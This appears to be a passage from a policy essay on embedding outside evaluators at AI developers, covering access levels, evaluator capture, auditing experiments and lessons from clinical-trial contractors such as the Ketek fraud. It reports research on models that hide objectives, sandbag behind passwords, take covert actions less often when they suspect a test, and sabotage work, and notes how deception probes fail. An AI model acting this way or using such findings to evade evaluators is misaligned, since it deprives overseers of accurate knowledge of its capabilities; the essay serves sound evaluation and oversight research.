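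The last choice is who hears about a serious problem and who must act on it. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to answer for the company's response, and unresolved concerns to go to the board or a similar body. They would eventually add a government body for the worst cases. A resident evaluator who could report directly to the board might have got OpenAI to act on its own team's early warning before the Hugging Face incident, if the board was willing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

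Broad scope, good access and a long stay mainly improve the information the developer receives. The public gains assurance only if the evaluators publish their findings and readers have reason to believe them.

### Resident inspectors in other industries

Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses have long had resident inspectors. According to Charnock and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. In meat plants, workers may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

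These precedents show that inspectors can work on site for years in industries with valuable secrets. But all these inspectors are government employees with legal powers. A meat plant that locks out its inspector has to stop slaughtering, while an AI developer that sends its evaluators home can keep training its models. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor either, which limits Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

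The precedents are more useful for showing how to protect secrets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable room and workstations, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer, where every visit is logged and no copies can be taken away. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls for AI evaluators, including company-managed devices, records of what evaluators open, checks on material leaving the building, and separation from unrelated work, as well as the waiting period before joining a competitor.

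Some of these controls also let the developer watch the evaluator. A company that manages the evaluator's laptop and reads their notes can tell which problem they are about to find, and has time to prepare an explanation. It would help to have a neutral third party hold the notes and to limit who inside the company can read the access logs.

Developers also face a legal risk that confidentiality agreements can't remove. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an AI evaluator's findings in the same way. While embedding remains voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing to admit evaluators.

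### Whether closeness breeds capture

The main objection to embedding evaluators is that it encourages capture, in which evaluators come to serve the interests of the developer they are evaluating. An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's engineers for a year will probably come to like some of them and see problems the way they do.

The quasi-rent that the developer can threaten to take away also grows as the evaluator learns more about the developer's systems. The continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend is best for finding faults, but it also gives the developer the most leverage over the evaluator who has to report them. They suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. Review looks like the better remedy because it keeps the knowledge that rotation would lose.

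Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The argument relies partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic can also end outside evaluators' access to the company whenever it wants, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that access as permanent.

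Evaluators have proposed their own safeguards. The AI Evaluator Forum is a coalition of evaluation organisations, including METR, which the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. On 18 September it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

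- Evaluators should be independent. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the board. Developers should have limited time to request redactions, and only for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
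- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees.

These conditions deal fairly well with money but do less about friendship and future jobs. The letter refers to AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the Forum published in December 2025. But Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. A developer could offer an evaluator a much better-paid job during an assessment. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose would largely close this gap, but it would make recruitment somewhat harder.

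Future access is a harder problem. The signatories want protection from retaliation, but a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason, and nobody could easily prove that an unwelcome report was the cause.

Admitting several evaluators is the most promising of the five conditions, because a developer would have to influence all of them. In the earlier illustrative figures, an embedded evaluator under pressure found 70% of serious faults and reported half of those, so the public learned of 35%. If a second evaluator finds the same faults and decides separately whether to report them, the public learns of 52.5%, close to the 56% it would learn of from one evaluator under no pressure. But if both evaluators withhold the same faults, the figure stays at 35%.

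The evaluators' ties to one another therefore matter. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members share funders and staff with each other and with the AI industry. Three organisations that depend on the same donors and host may provide little more protection than one. Developers should include some evaluators without these ties, even if they take longer to become useful.

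METR's recent work at Anthropic is some evidence that an evaluator can work inside a developer without only trying to please it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

However, the terms of the work were weaker than the Forum wants. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, so METR's independence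 matters even more.

The Forum's conditions would make capture less likely and easier to notice, but they can't prevent it while the developer chooses the evaluators. The signatories themselves want embedding to supplement other oversight. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with a larger body of auditors who have less access but more independence. Having both would give the embedded evaluators a reason not to hide faults that an uninvited auditor might find.

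## How much access an evaluator needs to find problems

Experiments so far support the claim that evaluators need to see inside a model when its answers don't reveal a fault, for instance because somebody has tampered with the answers or because the model behaves better when it recognises a test. When the answers do contain the evidence, more queries and better tools can help more than deeper access. Both sides of the debate make broader claims. Supporters of in-house testing say that outside evaluators can't find the faults, so even honest ones are of little use. Supporters of embedding say that this won't change until companies let outside evaluators in.

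### What counts as access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Outside evaluators often get little of each. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

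| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probability the model gave each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
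| AL3 | White-box: all activations, the gradients (how outputs respond to small changes inside the model) and freedom to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

The information evaluators receive can include training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. It helps them decide where to look, as the training records did for OpenAI's staff after the Hugging Face break-in.

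The levels are convenient, but they combine kinds of access that a developer could grant separately. For example, an evaluator might have every internal document but only black-box access to the model. People also disagree about what each level includes. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) puts it in AL2. A contract that promised "AL2 access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model.

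Different tests need different depths of access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a survey of techniques by Tlaie and Farrell (2025), lists attacks on a model's safeguards and tests in unfamiliar settings as black-box work. An evaluator can look for a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) by checking the gradients for telltale patterns, but this takes at least grey-box access. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison is fair for some questions, but black-box tests can still reveal a good deal.

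### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of access with that of two other resources an evaluator could ask for: data, meaning the number of queries, and computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit using only what the auditor would be allowed to see. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries it had and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times. They then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well, to show how much of one resource could replace another.

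Their first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small binary classifiers with different gaps between two groups' rates of positive predictions. A model that approves loans for 70% of one group and 50% of the other, for example, has a gap of 0.2. Among reasonably large probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Giving the probe access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

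Access helped so little because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor with 4 queries sees two answers for each group. If each group gets a yes about half the time, estimating the gap by simple counting gives a standard error of 0.5, which makes the estimate almost worthless. With 100 queries, the standard error is 0.1.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. The auditor sends an input, and the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the answer while keeping the model's confidence about the same. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers for this task. They scored the probe by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

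When the probe had access only to the model's answer, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw number behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because that layer still carries traces of the input the model actually received. More queries improved the score up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the answer.

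No method detected manipulation without access, but access didn't make the auditor reliable. Even with those gains, the probe's average score was about 0.69, so it would still get nearly one comparison in three wrong. The result also depends on the developer cheating carefully. When Goyal and colleagues let the simulated developer pick a substitute without matching the model's confidence, the raw confidence number alone was enough to detect nearly all the manipulation.

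The third task was to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

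In these results, more transcripts could partly replace access to a model's hidden layers. The probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A developer that refused to reveal any activations could therefore offer thirty times as many transcripts, and the auditor would lose only a little accuracy. An auditor with both scored 0.98. The benefit of full access also varied between models. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.08. On Mistral's model, it scored 0.78 from the text alone, and full access added 0.21. A law that set the level of access by testing one model could therefore be wrong for another.

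The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On two models, it fell to about 0.5 when the lie was a wrong answer to a user who had announced a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts tended to make the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies, presumably because they overfit to the peculiarities of the lies in their training set.

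Finding problems in a frontier model is harder than the tasks these probes were given. The classifiers in the first two tasks took just five numbers as input, and the researchers trained the probes on more than a thousand other models whose faults they already knew. An evaluator usually has one very large model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. Goyal and colleagues also note that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. They didn't test dangerous capabilities or measure the value of access to weights, training data or documents.

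Their numbers are therefore a poor basis for a contract or a regulation, but the reason for the pattern probably applies to larger models. More queries reduce random error, but they can't supply information that the answers don't contain.

An evaluator that settles for querying a model instead of deeper access may still depend on the developer for those queries. METR takes no payment from developers, but it accepted free API credits for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (METR, 2026).

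### Searching for planted faults

In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors ran a test closer to a real evaluation. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then asked teams of researchers to identify it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

People often cite this auditing game as evidence for deeper access. It is some evidence, but a single failure is little basis for estimating how often teams with API access would fail. If they normally succeeded nine times out of ten, one game in ten would still end this way. The teams may also have differed in skill, and because access to weights and training data came together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

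Anthropic's follow-up to the game, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, explains that people can't play twice without already knowing the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play instead, since they can start afresh each time. An agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. When Anthropic used more computing power to run many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42% with no change in access.

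Access also mattered, because the key tools for winning were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and a search tool for its training data. Outsiders rarely get either. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on this same puzzle, so the results may overstate the agents' ability.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, in 56 versions of an open-weight model, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

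| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing many varied examples | 58.0% |
| The same help, but asking the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same help, but writing the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

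The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on similar models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

One explanation is that the investigator used its tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't tell the useful evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from it. Their investigator was a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might get more out of the same white-box tools. The best black-box tools were not available through an ordinary chat window, so a developer would have to permit them, but this still seems a much smaller request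 than access to a model's activations.

In the earlier illustrative figures, outside evaluators with black-box access needed to find only about a tenth more faults to match an in-house team. Better prompting tools improved success in AuditBench by far more than that, although success there isn't the same quantity as faults found.

Neither kind of tool did well against a team that was trying to defeat it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a collaboration between AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, prompting the models and using probes designed to detect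 deception in a model's activations. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three of the other models. That left one correct classification out of five, fewer than the two or three expected from random guessing.

The probes did better than the black-box methods on one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms. One of the odd habits, overusing double negatives, was enough to disrupt them. Permission to train the models was the most useful form of access. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test made every sandbagger perform at its full ability. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so after another 80 person-hours the team had still classified only two of the five correctly.

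This result is more encouraging for safety evaluation than the score suggests, because an evaluator mainly needs to know how capable a dangerous model is. A short round of fine-tuning could reveal that even without proving that the model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. They also note that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few for statistical guarantees.

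### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, its outputs mislead an evaluator even when the developer is honest.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need more than black-box access, mainly because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only the unedited model's behaviour would have reported 13.2%, little more than half the rate without the suspicion, and running more tests would not have corrected the error.

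Reading a model's reasoning reveals that it suspects a test only if it writes the suspicion down. Anthropic's Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic found signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% when it examined the model's activations. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representations linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, and some forms of misbehaviour became more common. Outside evaluators can't repeat these checks through a standard interface.

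Apollo wants evaluators to have at least the model's raw written reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it. If a company has a way to keep the model from recognizing that it is being tested, and uses it in its own tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to use it too. More generally, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

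Apollo would benefit from these rules, but its central point doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, since much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. A better objection is that the white-box methods are unproven. The deception probes made errors on double negatives, and a detector of test recognition could fail in a similar way. Suppressing a representation might also change something else in the model, so a rise in misbehaviour doesn't prove that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test.

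Test recognition also weakens some results more than others. If a black-box evaluator gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the model clearly has that ability, because it can't fake success. If the evaluator finds no dangerous ability, the model may have deliberately underperformed. The problem is worst for propensities, because a model can easily behave well during a test. More realistic tests would help, but a black-box evaluator would have no good way to check whether the model had recognised them as tests.

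### What each kind of access puts at risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert set out the security risks of access in a study for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with financial support from Google. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. They rated each kind of access as low, medium or high for its contribution to each of eight kinds of harm. The right-hand column below lists the harms for which each kind of access was rated high. The middle column is an inference from the experiments and incidents described so far.

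| Access | What evaluators gain | Harms rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Evidence of faults that show in the answers | Bypassing safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | A chance to detect tampering, lies and unspoken test recognition | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | The best way yet tested to undo sandbagging | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, use of the model to cause harm, access that outlasts its permission |
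| Training data | A chance to trace a fault to its origin | Copying the model's capabilities, accidental exposure |
| The company's test results | Blind spots and weaknesses to follow up | Accidental exposure |
| Computing infrastructure | A check on the systems around the model | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts its permission |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the power to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, but it also worked best against sandbagging. Access to training data helped Anthropic's agents find the hidden objective, though developers' worries about trade secrets are most justified for this kind of access.

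A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the harm is likely. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, and most of their examples don't involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. That is a good reason not to send evaluators a copy of the weights, but they could still study a model that stays on the developer's computers.

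The matrix obscures this distinction because it puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. Seeing one layer's activations gives someone far less than copying the weights, which gives them the model itself. In the lie-detection experiment, one layer still provided nearly all the benefit. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box tools without handling the weights. Partial access still carries some risk, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities it returned.

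Fine-tuning can also be safer than its ratings suggest. Hurel and colleagues recommend doing it in an isolated environment (a sandbox). If the evaluator retrains a separate copy there and the company deletes it afterwards, the public model never changes. They also recommend credentials that expire automatically, which would remove much of the risk that evaluators keep access after their permission ends.

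Black-box access also carries risks. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. Anyone with an account can try this, so letting a vetted evaluator send queries adds little risk once a model is public. Most of the extra risk comes from giving evaluators access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

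On-site work avoids many of the problems of remote access. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called it the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. The visits to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 showed that companies can arrange it.

### An experiment that would settle the disagreement

No published experiment has given in-house and outside teams the same model with planted faults and compared what they found. Anthropic has done something like the in-house half. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who does similar audits before Anthropic's releases had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

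The test was easy because nobody had trained the saboteur models to hide. Even so, the automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and was lost when the auditor summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs also misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's own work and on coding tasks that resembled it. An outsider who didn't know what that work looked like might have sent the models the wrong requests.

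A fair comparison of in-house and outside evaluators would give some in-house teams only black-box access and some outside teams full access. Otherwise, the in-house teams might do better only because they had better access, which a developer could give to anyone. A third party should plant the faults and include some harmless models, so that a team can't succeed by reporting faults in every model. All the teams should have the same hours and computing budget.

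The organisers should plant at least some of the faults early in training, while the developer's staff monitor the run as usual. If the organisers altered only finished models, insiders would start out knowing no more about the faults than outsiders, and the experiment would leave out the insiders' main advantage, which is having watched the model train.

The experiment needs more attempts when the difference in success rates is smaller. The earlier guesses were 80% for in-house testers, 70% for embedded evaluators and 40% for black-box testers. If these are right, the experiment would need about 23 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between in-house and black-box testers. For in-house testers and embedded evaluators, it would need about 290 in each group, more than the field could staff with human experts.

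AI auditors can repeat an audit hundreds of times. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 896 times with each set of tools. Experiments like this could measure fairly cheaply what each kind of access adds, although a developer would have to let somebody run them on a frontier model. AI auditors can't stand in for an employee who has watched a model train for months, so the value of that experience would have to be measured in a smaller experiment with people, which could detect only a large difference.

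## Which work can be contracted out: evidence from clinical trials

No published experiment compares in-house and outside AI evaluators fairly, but drug companies have divided similar work between employees and contractors since the 1980s. They tend to contract out work that they can specify in advance and check afterwards, and to keep work that requires noticing the unexpected. Their experience is useful for deciding which evaluations an AI developer can contract out, but much less useful for deciding whose results the public should believe, because the contractors work for the drug companies.

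### What a contract research organization does

In a clinical trial, a company called the sponsor pays to test a drug on people. It recruits doctors at universities, hospitals and private practices to treat the patients and record the results on standard forms. Monitors visit these doctors, check the forms against the patients' charts and sort out problems. Until the mid-1980s, monitors were the sponsor's own employees. A contract research organization (CRO) is a firm that sponsors hire to do this monitoring and often other parts of the trial, such as data management and statistics. By 2010, outsourcing of all kinds made up over a quarter of the drug industry's research spending, according to PharmExec's *When Gurus Get It Wrong*.

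The sponsor chooses the contract research organization (CRO), pays it and checks its work, usually by sending staff to recheck forms against charts at a few of the largest sites. Inspectors from regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also visit. If the CRO does bad work, the sponsor still has to answer for it. *Beyond Compliance* (2025), from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), says "you can delegate tasks, but you can't delegate responsibility."

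The drug industry doesn't treat a CRO as an independent check. The economist Pierre Azoulay found in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (2004) that FDA reviewers generally didn't know whether a sponsor had outsourced the trial they were reviewing, and that drug companies didn't claim outsourcing made their results more credible. A CRO is therefore more like Irregular, which set up test environments for Anthropic and Meta, than like METR or the UK's AISI.

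### Which trials companies outsourced

Azoulay studied 6,826 trials that 53 companies sponsored between 1995 and 1999. Companies outsourced 17% of them, and the yearly share tripled over the period, from 7.7% to 22.9%. The outsourced trials differed from the rest on average:

| | Kept in house | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 5,642 | 1,184 |
| Share of sites at academic medical centres | 65% | 45% |
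| Number of sites | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Planned length | 32 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Number of different medical procedures | 15.6 | 17.1 |

Azoulay explains the pattern by dividing a monitor's work into producing data and producing knowledge. Producing data means collecting and checking information in existing categories, such as checking whether the blood pressure on a form matches the chart. Producing knowledge means finding new categories, causes or explanations.

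One biotechnology company, for example, was testing a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs and couldn't understand why patients were joining so slowly. Its monitors noticed that private clinics were recruiting much more slowly than academic centres. The trial required a lung biopsy, which the academic centres could analyse the same day, while the private clinics had to send samples away and wait. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and recruitment improved. The monitors were the company's own employees, and a contract would not have listed looking into the biopsies as a task, because the company didn't yet know they were the problem.

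A CRO can count the forms a monitor checks and the errors that slip through, and it bases bonuses and promotions largely on such numbers. This makes monitors work hard on the forms and neglect everything else. One manager told Azoulay that with a CRO, "Anything beyond the contract you do not get." Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitor earns $10 for each form and checks one every six minutes. Spending an eight-hour day investigating something odd would cost the monitor $800, however valuable the discovery might be to the client. A salaried employee would lose nothing by investigating, and might be promoted if the boss noticed.

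If this is right, we would expect companies to keep trials in house when they most need new knowledge. Azoulay measured that need by the share of a trial's sites that were at academic centres, because companies choose academic doctors partly for their curiosity. With other features held constant, a trial with the average share of academic sites had a 17.3% chance of going to a CRO, compared with 14.0% for a trial run entirely at academic sites. The difference is modest, but it persisted when Azoulay compared trials of the same drug, so it isn't due only to differences between drugs.

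The types of trial that companies outsourced also fit this pattern. Companies outsourced 34% of ulcer trials but only 11% of transplant trials. They outsourced fewer than one in ten of the earliest cancer trials, which often give a drug to people for the first time. Companies were also more likely to outsource a trial whose patients were concentrated at a few sites, where rechecking a small sample of charts covers much of the data.

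Specific assets seem to matter less in this explanation than in the usual account of make-or-buy decisions, since monitors use ordinary computers that would be equally useful to another client. Azoulay could test only roughly whether companies keep work in house when they expect to renegotiate. Longer trials, which probably need more changes, were less likely to go to CROs, but the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

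The data don't record what each CRO did, and they leave out trials in which the CRO itself negotiated the doctors' contracts. Those trials were probably more routine than the rest. The data also show which trials companies chose to outsource, but not whether the CROs did them worse. CROs may also have changed since the 1990s. Balconi and Lorenzi (2017), in *The increasing role of contract research organizations*, complain that economists have almost completely neglected these firms and at most describe them as doing routine clinical tasks.

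### Why close relationships broke down

Sponsors wanted contract research organizations (CROs) that would notice problems and suggest solutions. In the 1990s, some tried to get them by replacing one-off contracts with long partnerships. Azoulay (2003), in *Agents of Embeddedness*, describes interviews at six drug and biotechnology companies, three of which had recently tried this and failed. One of the six was using 24 CROs.

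The same companies, and often the same managers, worked well with central laboratories, the contractors that analyse patients' blood and tissue samples. Five of the six companies had lasting relationships with a few laboratories, and one sent 80% of its laboratory work to a single supplier. The managers were capable of keeping a supplier, so something about CROs must have caused the trouble.

Staff turnover was part of the problem. The owner of a small CRO put turnover in the industry at 25% to 30% a year, while a sales manager at a large laboratory put turnover there at 5%. If people leave independently, a team of four has about a 32% chance of staying intact for a year at 25% turnover, and an 81% chance at 5%. A client that spent months teaching a CRO's team its way of working would probably have to start again with someone new. Clients also complained that CROs promised experienced teams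 and then substituted beginners. They couldn't enforce the promise, because nobody could prove that the experienced people hadn't resigned.

Doctors running trials have also complained about turnover. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Sekeres Calls for Contract Research Organization Reform*, more than 80 leading European blood specialists backed an editorial by the cancer doctor Mikkael Sekeres that criticised CRO monitors and asked for more room for judgement.

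Payment terms made matters worse. When sponsors paid for time and materials, CROs bid low to win the job and then charged extra for every change. Some sponsors switched to fixed prices for each item of work, in contracts that could list more than 200 items. This made bills easier to check but encouraged CROs to finish one item before starting the next, even when doing several at once would have sped up the trial.

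The most basic problem was that sponsors needed to be able to dismiss CROs easily. A drug can fail at any time, and a company that had hired enough monitors for its busiest year would have to lay many of them off in a bad one. Sponsors protected their own staff from layoffs by giving the extra work to CROs. But a CRO that might lose the contract in 30 days had little reason to train a team for that client or keep it together. During one partnership, the drug supply ran out for a long period, and the sponsor paid a dedicated team to do nothing.

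Azoulay, Repenning and Zuckerman (2010), in *Nasty, Brutish, and Short*, conclude that attempts at close relationships fail when the two sides don't recognise how little they can credibly promise each other. A contractor's lack of commitment comes with being able to end the contract, but managers who mistake it for bad performance replace the contractor, and may end up worse off than if they had accepted the trade-off. The problem seems to have persisted, since ACRP's *We Can Do Better* (2025) still describes "transactional" relationships between sponsors, CROs and trial sites as holding trials back.

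AI developers could easily repeat this. They need many testers just before a launch and fewer afterwards, and launch dates move. A developer that hires a testing firm for three weeks at a time shouldn't expect it to keep the same people available or to invest in understanding the developer's systems. One drug company couldn't promise any laboratory a fixed amount of work, so as a compromise it promised to use only two. A developer could make a similar promise to two or three evaluators without knowing how many models it will release next year.

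### What the Ketek contractor noticed

Ketek (telithromycin) was an antibiotic made by Aventis, now part of Sanofi. To test its safety, Aventis ran Study 3014, which had about 24,000 patients, and hired a contract research organization (CRO) called PPD to monitor the trial. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the record of a congressional hearing.

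Aventis paid doctors $400 for each patient they enrolled. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407, more than any other doctor in the study. Another site in the same town enrolled 12.

In February 2002, PPD sent a senior monitor, Ann Marie Cisneros, to the site. She found problems with every consent form examined, including one apparent forgery. Patients had supposedly enrolled within minutes of one another, or when the office was closed. PPD also found that blood results from different patients were suspiciously alike, as if the site had divided one person's sample among several patients.

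PPD described all this to Aventis in a conference call on 4 March. Aventis asked a statistician to analyse the blood results, and told PPD that the results did not indicate misconduct. It then included the site's data in the study report it completed that July. Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator, told the committee that Aventis had used the wrong standard. The company was prepared to submit the data unless somebody found fraud, but data collected carelessly would also have been unreliable.

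A routine FDA inspection led to the discovery of the fraud. In its notice to Kirkman-Campbell, the FDA says the doctor falsified forms and invented a patient. Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty to one of 21 counts and received a 57-month prison sentence. *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office, quotes a 2004 internal FDA memo that found "multiple instances of fraud" and no grounds for confidence in the data from any site in the study.

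PPD found the fault and reported it to its client, Aventis, but the warning went no further. PPD's contract required it to tell Aventis about doctors who broke the study's rules, but its chief executive testified that it had no authority to remove a doctor or report one to the FDA. Cisneros also called the ethics board responsible for protecting the study's patients, which worked under contract for Aventis. A staff member there wrote a memo about the call, but nobody passed it on. When the FDA began to inspect the site, PPD's lawyers called Cisneros twice, mentioned a confidentiality agreement, and advised against speaking to the FDA without Aventis's approval and PPD's lawyers present.

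Aventis denied knowing about the fraud. Loveland could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it knew, and prosecutors declined the case. A Sanofi-Aventis executive told the committee that the company had put great effort into checking the site and that there was no clear rule on when to call the FDA, but the executive wished the company had called. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reported that the FDA blamed the sponsor for not acting.

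Keeping the monitoring in house might not have helped, because an Aventis employee had already reviewed 327 of the site's consent forms in January. In DeAngelo's terms, the sponsor's staff and the contractor were both likely to find the fault, but neither told the regulator. An AI testing firm whose contract lets it report only to the developer would be in PPD's position. Its findings might be very useful to the developer, but its involvement would not make the developer's public claim of a clean result more credible.

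### When routine work goes wrong

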